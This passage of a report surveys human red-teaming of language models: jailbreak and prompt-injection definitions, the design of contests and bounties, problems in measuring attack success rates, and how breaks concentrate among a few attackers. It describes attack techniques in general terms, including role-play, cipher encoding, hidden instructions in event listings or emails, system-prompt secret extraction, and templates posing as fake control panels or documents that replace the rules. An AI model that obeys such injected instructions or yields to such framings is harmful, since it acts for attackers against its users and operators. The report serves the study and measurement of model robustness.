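# Human red-teamers and what makes manual jailbreaking effective

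## Jailbreaks, red-teamers and how success is counted

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection, much of it from the internet. At this stage it will continue almost anything a user types, including instructions for making a poison. Developers then train it to be an assistant by giving it example answers written by people and rewarding it for the kind of answer that human raters prefer. Part of this is safety training, which makes the model decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or a weapon. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal. Safety training usually leaves the forbidden knowledge in the model and only makes ordinary questions unlikely to draw it out.

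Some developers add a second barrier called a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens traffic and blocks forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that the AI company Anthropic built. One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another estimates, after each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer, whether the full answer will be harmful, and cuts it off once the estimate passes a threshold. In Anthropic's automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that its developers had kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which is why a developer can't block everything that looks faintly suspicious.

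A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do what its safety training or filters should prevent. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission or in good faith, to find its failures before others exploit them. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, classes jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks", in which the attacker is the system's own user and only needs to be able to send it prompts. NIST traces manual jailbreaks to two weaknesses. Some, such as role-play, exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put the request into a form that the model understands but that its safety training hardly covered, such as a cipher or a less common language.

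### Prompt injection is a different attack

People often use "prompt injection" as a synonym for jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term, objected to this. By his definitions, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking targets the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection targets an application that combines a developer's trusted instructions with someone else's untrusted text in one prompt. NIST also counts a user adding instructions to the developer's own as "direct" prompt injection, so the same act can be called both jailbreaking and prompt injection.

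In indirect injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or code file that a model reads while working for someone else. Because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel, it may treat the hidden text as an instruction. The user is often the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

The distinction matters because some of the best data on human attackers comes from injection contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), describes a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models working as agents with tools such as email or a code editor. In one scenario, attackers had to write hidden text that made an agent mark a notice of a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary for the user.

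Such a contest can show a good deal about attackers, including how unevenly they succeed, how much persistence helps, and whether an attack on one model works on another. Some tactics also carry over, since NIST notes that injectors borrow jailbreaking techniques. But the contest can't measure how readily a model gives out forbidden information. Marking an email as read is harmless when the user asks for it, so there is no reason to train a model to refuse it. An agent that does it for an attacker has mistaken the attacker's instruction for the user's. A model could plausibly resist injections well but jailbreaks poorly, or the reverse. The contest also limited each attack to a single turn, which excludes attacks that develop over a long conversation, and it showed contestants the full earlier conversation and the exact action they had to cause.

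### Who does the attacking

Crowdworkers do red-teaming as one paid online task among others, usually without special training. Hobbyists attack public models in their spare time, out of curiosity or for reputation, and many share what they find. They produced the "Do Anything Now" role-play prompts that spread online in early 2023. Contest entrants work against a deadline for prizes and vary widely in experience. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues report offered $40,000 in total.

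Bounty hunters get paid only for results. Anthropic invited 405 people to test its early classifiers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works almost unchanged across many forbidden requests. With contracted experts, a company selects people and pays them for their work. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) used such a team. Most of its members had already red-teamed at least three leading language models before their release, but only a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity.

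These labels describe working arrangements more than kinds of people, and one person can hold several of them in a year. The arrangement probably affects which jailbreaks people find and report. A bounty for universal jailbreaks gives people little reason to report a trick that worked once, while a contest that counts breaks rewards reusing a working trick in the next scenario.

### Why success rates from different studies do not compare

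Studies usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the study's judge accepts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two such rates is meaningful only if both are good measurements of comparable quantities. They give the example of a drug trial that compares two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, and they find the same kind of error in well-cited jailbreaking papers.

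Part of the trouble with attack success rate is that papers count different things. In many papers, it is the share of forbidden requests for which at least one attack worked, not the share of attacks that worked, as the name suggests. Studies of human attackers vary even more in what they count.

| Study | One unit | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | one chat with an agent | in most scenarios, the agent takes the harmful action and its final reply hides it | 0.5% to 8.5% of chats, depending on the model |
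| Li and colleagues | one forbidden request, with up to three people working 30 minutes each | a harmful answer that both human reviewers and a model accept | 70.4% of requests, against a defence called Cygnet |
| Sharma and colleagues | one report covering ten forbidden questions | answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives | no report succeeded |

The 70.4% and 8.5% figures are barely comparable. Even within one dataset, the success rate depends heavily on the unit counted. The injection contest produced 8,648 breaks from 271,588 chats, or 3.2%. But contestants sent only 67,634 of their attacks to the judge, and the same breaks are 12.8% of those. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model there, in 0.5% of chats but in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Counting per person would give another figure, the share of contestants who achieved at least one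 break.

The number of tries can matter more than the quality of the attack. If one try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. So

P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten tries, 39.5% in fifty and about 98% (1 − 0.99^392) in 392. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. For their own method, they drew 392 answers per request, eight from each of 49 settings of the model, and scored the most promising one. They drew only one answer per request for the rival.

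Asking the same question repeatedly is a strong baseline for comparing jailbreaks. Chouldechova's team asked Llama 2 7B Chat 160 supposedly forbidden questions without a jailbreak, fifty times each, at a setting that makes its answers very random. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer was counted as a success. In an earlier study of the same model, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88%, though that study used a different judge.

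The formula applies to one task at a time and assumes that the tries are independent and that p stays the same. If p averages 1% over a hundred tasks, 392 tries at each will break about 98 of them when every task has a p of 1%, but only one when that task always gives way and the rest never do. Opus 4.5 lies somewhere between. Its roughly 12,000 chats would have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios if they had been spread evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, but they broke 13. This is only a rough check, because contestants did not spread their effort evenly. The formula's assumptions are even less realistic for human attackers, because a person reads the last reply and changes the next try.

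The measured success rate also depends on the judge, which may be a person, a program or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that truly fail half the time and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of real breaks and wrongly flags 16% of safe answers, so the expected measured success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The second system looks clearly worse, but the 14-point gap comes entirely from judging error.

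Actual judges can be further off than that. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A classifier built for this task caught 97% of the successful jailbreaks, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was safe. Three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a study of repeated sampling, the measured success rate per answer ranges from 0.12% to 4.4%, depending on which set of labels is used.

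*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) raises the problem that judging errors also accumulate with the number of tries. The formula for repeated tries applies to these errors too. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers would, over 392 tries, report at least one break 98% of the time on a model that never broke.

The last thing to check is the difficulty of both the requests and the target. One of the 160 questions above was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which hardly any provider's rules forbid. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten questions on political activity would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. The study that introduced those ten questions had presented success above 80% on them, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

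A model behind good classifiers is a very different target from a bare model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a newer Anthropic classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. They counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning methods that get more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Their red-teamers found two in 226,000 queries.

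Comparisons within one study are more reliable. In the injection contest, the models appeared under random names, most faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and the same scoring rules applied to all. The ranking of models therefore deserves some trust, though Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the absolute rates as a measure of security in real use.

### Four meanings of "effective"

An effective red-teamer or method can be one that succeeds often, succeeds against hard targets, generalises, or exposes a new kind of failure. Someone can do very well on one of these and poorly on the rest.

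The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt measures how often attacks succeed. It is the easiest measure of success to inflate, because attacking a weak model is enough to raise it. Contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at 17 times the rate at which they broke Claude Opus 4.5.

Success on hard targets is rarer and seems to involve better attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on every model, the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5, a small sample, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A hard target may also remain unbroken only because the right people haven't attacked it. NIST warns that tests can miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find. For example, no bounty hunter found a universal jailbreak for one of Cunningham and colleagues' systems, but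 experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

A method can generalise across many requests, which makes it universal, or across several models, which NIST calls transferable. In the injection contest, one contestant used the widest-ranging template, with nearly the same wording each time, to achieve 63 breaks across 21 of 41 scenarios and nine models. These can be counted as 63 successes or as one method, depending on the purpose of the count. Sharma and colleagues argue that generality is what matters for the most dangerous uses, because making a chemical weapon takes many correct answers in a row and a non-expert cannot check them.

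A success rate may barely reflect the discovery of a new kind of failure. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming works as an existence proof, where the aim is to find one good example and no measurement follows. One report in Anthropic's bounty programme looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic did not count it as a jailbreak of the classifiers, but the report revealed a flaw that no test of the classifiers alone would have found.

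## How human red-teaming campaigns are run

In a red-teaming campaign, many people attack one or more target models under common rules. The organiser recruits the attackers, chooses the failures they should look for, builds an interface, writes instructions, sets the pay or prizes, appoints a judge and decides who may see the results. These choices affect what the campaign finds, sometimes in ways that can't be seen from its headline success rate.

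### From paid crowdwork to public contests

Early campaigns used paid crowdworkers. In 2021, Xu and colleagues at Meta asked workers to chat with a bot and get it to use offensive language. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reprints the instructions. Meta defined hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, capped each message at 30 words and told workers to avoid swearing themselves. The ban on swearing pushed workers towards innocent-looking prompts, and the cap ruled out the long role-play prompts that hobbyists began sharing two years later. Workers also judged whether each reply was acceptable. In 2022, Anthropic gave its crowdworkers the looser task of making an AI assistant "behave badly".

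Public events and games followed in 2023. Visitors to DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, attacked language models in person. The HackAPrompt competition offered prizes for prompts that made a model ignore its developer's instructions. In Tensor Trust, an online game, players wrote prompts to protect their own accounts and to break into other people's. HackAPrompt and Tensor Trust left public collections of attacks. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) points out that the defences in these collections were only prompts and simple rules, and that the collections contain no multi-turn conversations.

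In one contest at an academic conference on machine-learning security, attackers tried to extract a six-character secret from a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. In the first phase, teams built defences from a system prompt, a short program that filtered the output and a second model that also filtered it. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 defences. They required the model to remain useful for other requests, because a model can keep any secret by refusing everything.

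In the second phase, teams attacked each other's defences. They could practise freely on copies with random secrets before trying to extract a fixed secret in a limited number of scored tries. Of 163 registered teams, 65 attacked and 35 broke at least one defence, and every defence was broken at least once. The teams held 137,063 chats, of which 5,461 (4%) ended in a correct guess. The 4% mixes practice with scored tries, so it is a poor estimate of how often a prepared attack worked. The count is also slightly noisy because a team that extracted one character per chat got credit only for the last chat, though the organisers found such cases rare.

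About 32% of the successful chats contained more than one message from the attacker, compared with 18% of the unsuccessful ones. The earlier messages may have helped, since some of the winning teams said they opened with harmless questions to make the model more cooperative. Teams may also have simply continued the chats that were going well.

### The 2025 agent red-teaming challenge

Gray Swan, an American AI security company, runs an online platform called the Arena where people attack models for prizes. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, Gray Swan hosted a contest there with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers helped pay for the contest. The targets were 22 models working as agents, some not yet released. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports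 that almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

Gray Swan recruited publicly and made some effort to attract beginners. The contest rules, in Gray Swan's *agent red teaming*, reserved $100 each for the first 50 newcomers to score a break and promised the ten best contestants fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and UK AISI. A contestant known as Clovis Mint, one of five who tied for the most breaks, now works at Gray Swan as a red-team engineer. Contestants choose to enter, and many probably stay because they are good at it, so their results are weak evidence of what an average user could do.

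The organisers wrote 44 scenarios by hand and released them in four weekly waves. Each scenario gave an agent a job, rules and usually some simulated tools, and told the contestant exactly what violation to cause. In one, the contestant had to make a medical clerk disclose another patient's record. In another, the contestant had to make a sales agent sell at least 1,250 vials of insulin at ten times the legal maximum price, with the agent knowing that this was wrong. In an indirect scenario, the contestant wrote the description of one event in a list of local events, and that text had to make the agent delete the user's calendar. Many of these violations only break an operator's rules, so the contest measured prompt injection at least as much as jailbreaking.

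Contestants chatted with the agents through a web interface and got feedback in real time, so they could revise an attack immediately. The models appeared under names such as Polaris and Vega, which made it harder to rely on a model's reputation or look up published attacks on it. The instructions defined the forbidden behaviours, gave some examples and set specific rules of engagement. At 373 words, they were the longest of five sets that Feffer and colleagues examined in detail.

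With 1.8 million attempts, most of the judging had to be automatic. In some scenarios, a small program checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call with the right details. In others, three language models read the whole conversation and voted. Some scenarios used both. A contestant who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model a limited number of times a day, and after that ask UK AISI for a human decision.

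Contestants appeal only when a break is rejected, so appeals don't correct breaks that were wrongly accepted. Zou and colleagues reviewed some of the accepted breaks and found several that met the criteria as written but not as intended. One contestant had to make an agent write in French, and got it to repeat "week-end", a French word that resembles the English one, 100 times. Another got the insulin agent to treat the vials as ten times as concentrated, which made the price seem fair. The researchers used a stricter judge when they later selected attacks for reuse, but the figure of 62,000 comes from the contest and probably includes some breaks like these.

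Gray Swan (2025) published the number of chats and breaks for every model. Here one attempt is one chat, whatever its length.

| Model | Breaks | Chats | Breaks per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,819 | 98,403 | 1.85% |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% |
| o1 | 2,073 | 80,895 | 2.56% |
| Command R | 3,833 | 103,121 | 3.72% |
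| Grok 2 | 3,470 | 83,715 | 4.15% |
| o3-mini | 3,073 | 72,599 | 4.23% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3,380 | 57,382 | 5.89% |
| Pixtral Large | 4,084 | 65,599 | 6.23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% |
| All 22 models | 62,137 | 1,797,957 | 3.46% |

Contestants broke every model in every scenario at least once, so the models differ only in how much work this took. Zou and colleagues think the 2.50% attack success rate for OpenAI's o3 may be too high, because o3 joined near the end, when contestants had weeks of practice and a stock of attacks that had worked on other models.

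The same paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, almost four times the 3.46% that follows from Gray Swan's totals. The most likely reason is the way the average was calculated. If each scenario counts equally, an easy one that was broken within a few chats affects the average as much as a hard one that took tens of thousands. The averages still differ widely by type of attack, at 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones. An organiser could therefore make the overall figure more alarming or more reassuring by changing the mix of scenarios.

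After the contest, the sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks to test their next models. Zou and colleagues kept 4,700 attacks, at most five for each pair of model and scenario, and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. Models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 attacks. The researchers planned a private leaderboard based on these attacks, partly to keep developers from fitting their models to known attacks.

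### What prizes reward

The challenge paid $171,800 to 161 people, and its main ranking was based on "unique breaks". Five contestants tied at 924 and were ordered by speed. That total is 21 × 44, which suggests that a unique break meant breaking one model in one scenario and that these five had broken nearly every available combination. If so, the ranking couldn't show which of the top attackers was best against hard targets.

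Such a rule also pushes contestants toward the harder models they have not yet broken, because breaking a weak model again in the same scenario does not improve their ranking. This would explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning drew 118,905 chats and Llama 3.1 405B only about half as many.

Other prizes went to the first person to break a given model in a given scenario, which favours people who start early with methods that already work. Competitors could rank quite differently across the prize categories. Clovis Mint came fourth on unique breaks but won $9,262 in total, more than the overall winner's $7,332.

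Contestants did not need to invent a new method. One template, in which they only had to swap in a different harmful request, worked in 58% of the scenarios tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In a smaller competition for over-refusals (harmless requests that a model refuses), Gray Swan offered $500 to each of the 20 people who found the most, but required each person's examples to differ meaningfully from one another. Without such a prize, contestants would have had little reason to report that a model was too cautious.

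Scoring rules also affect how many attempts fail, and therefore the success rate. In the contest that Debenedetti and colleagues ran, the best attacker was the team that extracted the most secrets in the fewest scored tries. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, has no penalty for failure but uses the success rate to break ties. Gray Swan used speed. The same person would have good reason to prepare each attack carefully under Debenedetti's rule and to send many rough ones under Gray Swan's, so the success rates could differ a lot even if skill and the models were the same.

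### Private bounties and the new arena

Some of the most sensitive testing is now open only to selected researchers. OpenAI runs a bounty for universal jailbreaks of its models' biological safeguards. It began as a limited challenge on GPT-5.5, and in July 2026 OpenAI made it permanent, starting with GPT-5.6. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*, the top reward doubled to $50,000, and OpenAI may pay less for useful findings that fall short of a universal jailbreak. Researchers must apply, meet OpenAI's criteria and sign a non-disclosure agreement before they get access. Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026) warned applicants that selection isn't guaranteed. OpenAI's general bug bounty pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

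This design finds different things from an open contest. A large reward for one general method can justify weeks of work on a single idea, but most participants will earn nothing, so people who can't afford to work unpaid may not apply. Screening applicants also excludes people without a track record, which may be a real loss. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne.

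Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with an indirect prompt injection contest offering $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in 2024 clever red-teamers could usually jailbreak even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Models have become more robust since then, and attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up, so fewer people are both able and willing to red-team. The Arena's chat community still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people engaged.

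The new platform is therefore meant to train attackers as well as test models. It offers certificates, beginner challenges between contests, and a way for the best performers to join paid or private testing for Gray Swan's clients. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience, though he has an interest in saying so because his company needs recruits.

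| Campaign | Design | Scale | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaTML, 2024 | teams defend a secret, then attack other teams' defences | 163 teams registered, 137,063 chats | cash and travel grants for the best three attacks and defences |
| Agent red-teaming challenge, 2025 | open contest against anonymous agents | almost 2,000 people, about 1.8 million chats | $171,800, job interviews |
| OpenAI biology bounty, 2026 | selected applicants seek a universal jailbreak | one model at the start, GPT-5.6 | up to $50,000 |
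| Relaunched Arena, October 2026 | open contest in indirect injection, new scenarios weekly | about 15,000 in the platform's community | $300,000 in prizes |

### How instructions change the result

Real campaigns differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of their instructions. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 published works on red-teaming, 38 of them manual exercises and 190 automated methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and only some included examples or defined harm.

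They then tested the effect by simulation, starting with the instructions from five human campaigns, including the 2025 challenge and the crowdwork at Meta and Anthropic. A language model rewrote each set of instructions for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and loss of life with an example, step-by-step instructions for making a named poison. An attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each version, and an automated method then refined them using the target's replies. Across five target models, this made 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

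| Property of the instructions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / in between / specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of specificity varied across the three kinds of harm, which the averages don't show. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a narrow target helps by focusing the attacker, unless models are heavily guarded against that target or it leaves too little to explore.

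Specificity is the only property in the table that the researchers varied deliberately. The others came with the original instructions, of which there were only five sets. Only Anthropic's and the 2025 challenge's supplied examples, and only Meta's and the 2025 challenge's defined the harms. Each of the last two rows therefore compares two sets of instructions with three others, and any other difference between those sets could explain the result. The evidence on definitions is especially weak, with a p-value of 0.042 in the main test.

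A larger problem for this report is that a model played the attacker throughout, so any effect on human red-teamers is an inference. For definitions, that inference may be wrong. Feffer and colleagues suspect that a formal definition of harm triggers refusals, and an attacker model with safety training may refuse to carry out its task. A paid contestant has no such training and might do better knowing exactly which answers will count. Examples seem more likely to help people as well, but they could also lead everyone to try similar attacks, which a success rate wouldn't reveal. The main patterns appeared again with a stronger attacker model, but this doesn't show that they hold for people.

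A campaign can't show that a system is free of harms that nobody asked the attackers to look for. This is one conclusion from the study that does apply to human campaigns without much extrapolation.

### What non-disclosure terms hide

Campaigns differ greatly in how much outsiders can check. Debenedetti and colleagues told participants in advance that all chats would become public, and released them with the defences, so anyone can recount the successful attacks or apply another definition of success. In the 2025 challenge, the sponsors received all the attacks, but the public received only totals, a paper and selected examples. Seven of the 22 models remain anonymous at their developers' request, so readers can see that one of them had an attack success rate of 4.64% but not which company developed it.

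A private bounty can give outsiders much less information. If OpenAI announces no winner, they can't tell whether every attack failed, few people tried, or someone succeeded and signed an agreement not to discuss it. Even a published success would be hard to interpret without the number of participants and the time they spent. Anthropic published such figures for its classifier bounty, but a company that runs its own test can decide whether to publish them after seeing the results.

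Some of this secrecy is justified, since a working method for extracting biological weapons advice is dangerous to publish. Gray Swan also runs private arenas for developers, where, according to Kahn, vetted participants under non-disclosure agreements sometimes attack models without their usual guardrails. Public research on human red-teamers therefore relies heavily on open contests, whose tasks are safe enough to show to strangers. People who work on the most dangerous requests may use different methods or need much more time, but outsiders have little data to check this.

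## How unequally success is spread among attackers

In both contests and paid campaigns, a small minority of attackers usually makes most of the attempts and finds most of the breaks. They may be unusually skilled, or they may try far more often than everyone else. The usual measures of concentration cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is the share of all breaks made by the k attackers with the most breaks. Plotting this share for every k gives a cumulative curve. The curve is a straight line if everyone contributed equally, and it rises more steeply at the start the more a few people dominate.

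*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that users of Crucible, a public site of AI security puzzles, made an average of 128 attempts each, while the median user made 18 and the most active made 37,698. With activity this uneven, very few users are close to the average.

Another measure, the Kish effective sample size, turns concentration into a number of equal contributors. If person i contributes an amount w_i, then

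N_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

Four people who contribute equally give an N_eff of 4. If one of them contributes 97% and the others 1% each, N_eff falls to about 1.06. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) applies the formula to jailbreak methods instead of people and corrects for similarity, so ten rewordings of one idea count as roughly one method.

Calling a steep curve a power law, as people often do, is a much stronger claim than calling it steep. A quantity x follows a power law if its probability is proportional to x^(−α), usually only above some minimum value. If α is below 3, the variance is infinite in theory, so a campaign that recruited more people could keep finding someone far more successful than everyone before them. But *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) points out that other distributions look similar over a limited range, including the log-normal, in which the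 logarithm of x follows a bell curve.

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) proposes testing whether data follow a power law in three steps: estimate the exponent α and the minimum value, check whether the data plausibly fit that power law, and compare the fit with rival distributions. The paper also shows that a common shortcut, fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes, can fail badly. On artificial data with a true α of 2.5, two versions of the shortcut gave estimates of about 1.5.

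A single top-k share is not enough to tell whether success follows a power law or a log-normal distribution. Suppose that 50 of 464 people account for 88% of all successes. A power law with α of about 2.06 fits this, and so does a log-normal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of about 2.4. In a large population, the top 1% would hold about 77% of successes under the power law and 53% under the log-normal. Determining which distribution is closer requires the number of successes for each person.

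### Volume in the indirect injection contest

The figures of 50, 464 and 88% come from the indirect prompt injection contest introduced earlier, which Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and several AI developers. The contest lasted three weeks, according to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). Its 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored its final reply. The organisers asked for the developers' separate filters to be switched off, so contestants were attacking only the models.

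The organisers report that the top 50 users account for about 88% of the contest's 271,588 chats, of the attacks sent to the judge and of the 8,648 breaks alike. These equal shares reveal something about skill, because a person's breaks equal their attempts multiplied by their hit rate, the share of attempts that succeed. For any group,

hit rate of the group = overall hit rate × (share of breaks / share of attempts)

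If the same 50 people head each list, the ratio is 1 and their hit rate equals the average of 3.2%.

| Group, if the same 50 people lead on chats and breaks | Chats | Breaks | Chats per person | Breaks per chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50 | about 239,000 | about 7,610 | 4,780 | 3.2% |
| Other 414 | about 32,600 | about 1,040 | 79 | 3.2% |

On this reading, the leaders broke models 60 times as often as the others because they tried 60 times as often. They averaged nearly 230 chats a day, so many of their attempts were probably repeats or small variations.

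The organisers give the figure in a caption that doesn't specify whether all three curves rank users in the same order. Such curves normally rank people separately for each quantity, in which case equal shares are weaker evidence because the top people may differ. For example, if one contestant sends 90 chats and gets one break, and another sends ten and gets nine, the first has 90% of the chats and the second has 90% of the breaks, but their hit rates are about 1% and 90%.

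Part of the inference still holds. If no group of 50 holds more than 88% of the breaks, the 50 most active people, who sent 88% of the chats, can't have an above-average success rate, apart from rounding. They are also probably mostly the same people as the 50 with the most breaks. That second group averaged about 152 breaks each, a number that someone who sent 79 chats could not have reached even if every chat had succeeded.

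Rounding affects the leaders' hit rate less than everyone else's. If the leaders really had 86% of chats and 90% of breaks, their hit rate would be 3.3%, still close to the average, but the rate for everyone else would fall noticeably, to 2.3%. Volume would still explain most of the concentration, because the gap in hit rates would be tiny compared with the sixtyfold difference in attempts.

This accounting doesn't show that anyone could match the leaders by working longer. People who succeed early have more reason to continue, so skill may be one cause of volume. The leaders may also have spent more of their time on difficult models, in which case an average hit rate would reflect above-average skill. The group average can also hide large differences between members.

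### Skill that break counts hide

The same contest provides some evidence that a few people contributed more than a high volume of attacks. The organisers searched for groups of almost identically worded attacks that had succeeded in at least three scenarios, and found five.

| Template, by kind | Scenarios | Models | Breaks | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the task as a simulation with a fake control panel | 21 | 9 | 63 | one |
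| Poses as a formal document that replaces the usual rules | 8 | 5 | 11 | one |
| Uses visual formatting to make text look like high-priority rules | 7 | 6 | 18 | one |
| Assigns the model an invented ethical setting | 5 | 5 | 6 | one |
| Opens with harmless material before the hostile instruction | 3 | 9 | 19 | nine |

The four templates that worked in the most scenarios came from four different people. Together they account for 98 breaks, just over 1% of the contest's total. They would barely show up in a ranking by number of breaks, but a developer would probably learn more from the simulation template than from 63 unrelated tricks.

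Each template had a single contributor partly because the search method grouped attacks by similarity of wording. People who reuse their own text produce near-copies, but two contestants with the same idea and different wording could easily have ended up in separate groups. The organisers add that contestants may have drawn on techniques they already knew. The table therefore shows who wrote a widely reusable text, not necessarily who invented the idea.

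The timing of the breaks supports both explanations. Dziemian emphasises that breaks accumulated at a roughly constant rate with no plateau, as volume alone would produce. But for several models, the organisers saw the rate jump partway through. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, the jumps coincided with the discovery of templates that worked widely, and further attempts with these better methods then produced more breaks.

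Attackers also rarely broke the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.5, which accounted for only about 60 breaks, less than 1% of the total. Attacks that beat it usually worked on other models too, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same general pattern for the 2025 challenge. So breaking a strong model seems to matter more than breaking a weak one, but a pooled hit rate counts both equally. The number of different people who broke Opus 4.5 would measure rare skill better than the top-50 share.

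Other contests offer weaker evidence. In 2025, the security company Pangea ran one with three increasingly difficult "rooms", in which players made a chatbot reveal secret phrases and scored more for using fewer words. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that hundreds of players submitted nearly 330,000 prompts and that one professional hacker scored highest in all three rooms. Winning all three suggests skill, but this is one person's result in a vendor's own contest, and extra tries also help a player find a shorter prompt.

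In the 2025 agent challenge, the top ten people in Gray Swan's ranking had 8,955 unique breaks between them. If all of these are among the 62,137 breaks counted, ten people out of almost 2,000 supplied at least 14% of the total. Their share reflects both how much they attempted and how skilled they were, though ranking high by unique breaks requires breadth.

### Differences between crowdworkers in 2022

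Concentration also occurs outside contests with prizes. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic campaign in which crowdworkers tried to make an AI assistant behave badly. The 324 workers, all in the United States, held 38,961 conversations, each counted as one attack. About 50 of them, or 15%, produced about 80% of the attacks, an average of roughly 620 each, compared with 28 for each of the other workers.

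Pay explains some of this volume. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could do more sets. Some therefore wrote a fill-in-the-blank request for insults and changed only the target group and the first letter, so they could produce many attacks with little thought. The workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful.

This campaign is better suited than the injection contest to measuring individual skill, because the researchers assigned workers to models at random. The models came in three sizes and four types, from a plain language model to versions with safety training. Ganguli and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that can be written as

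score of attack j by worker i = effects of the target and the task + u_i + random error

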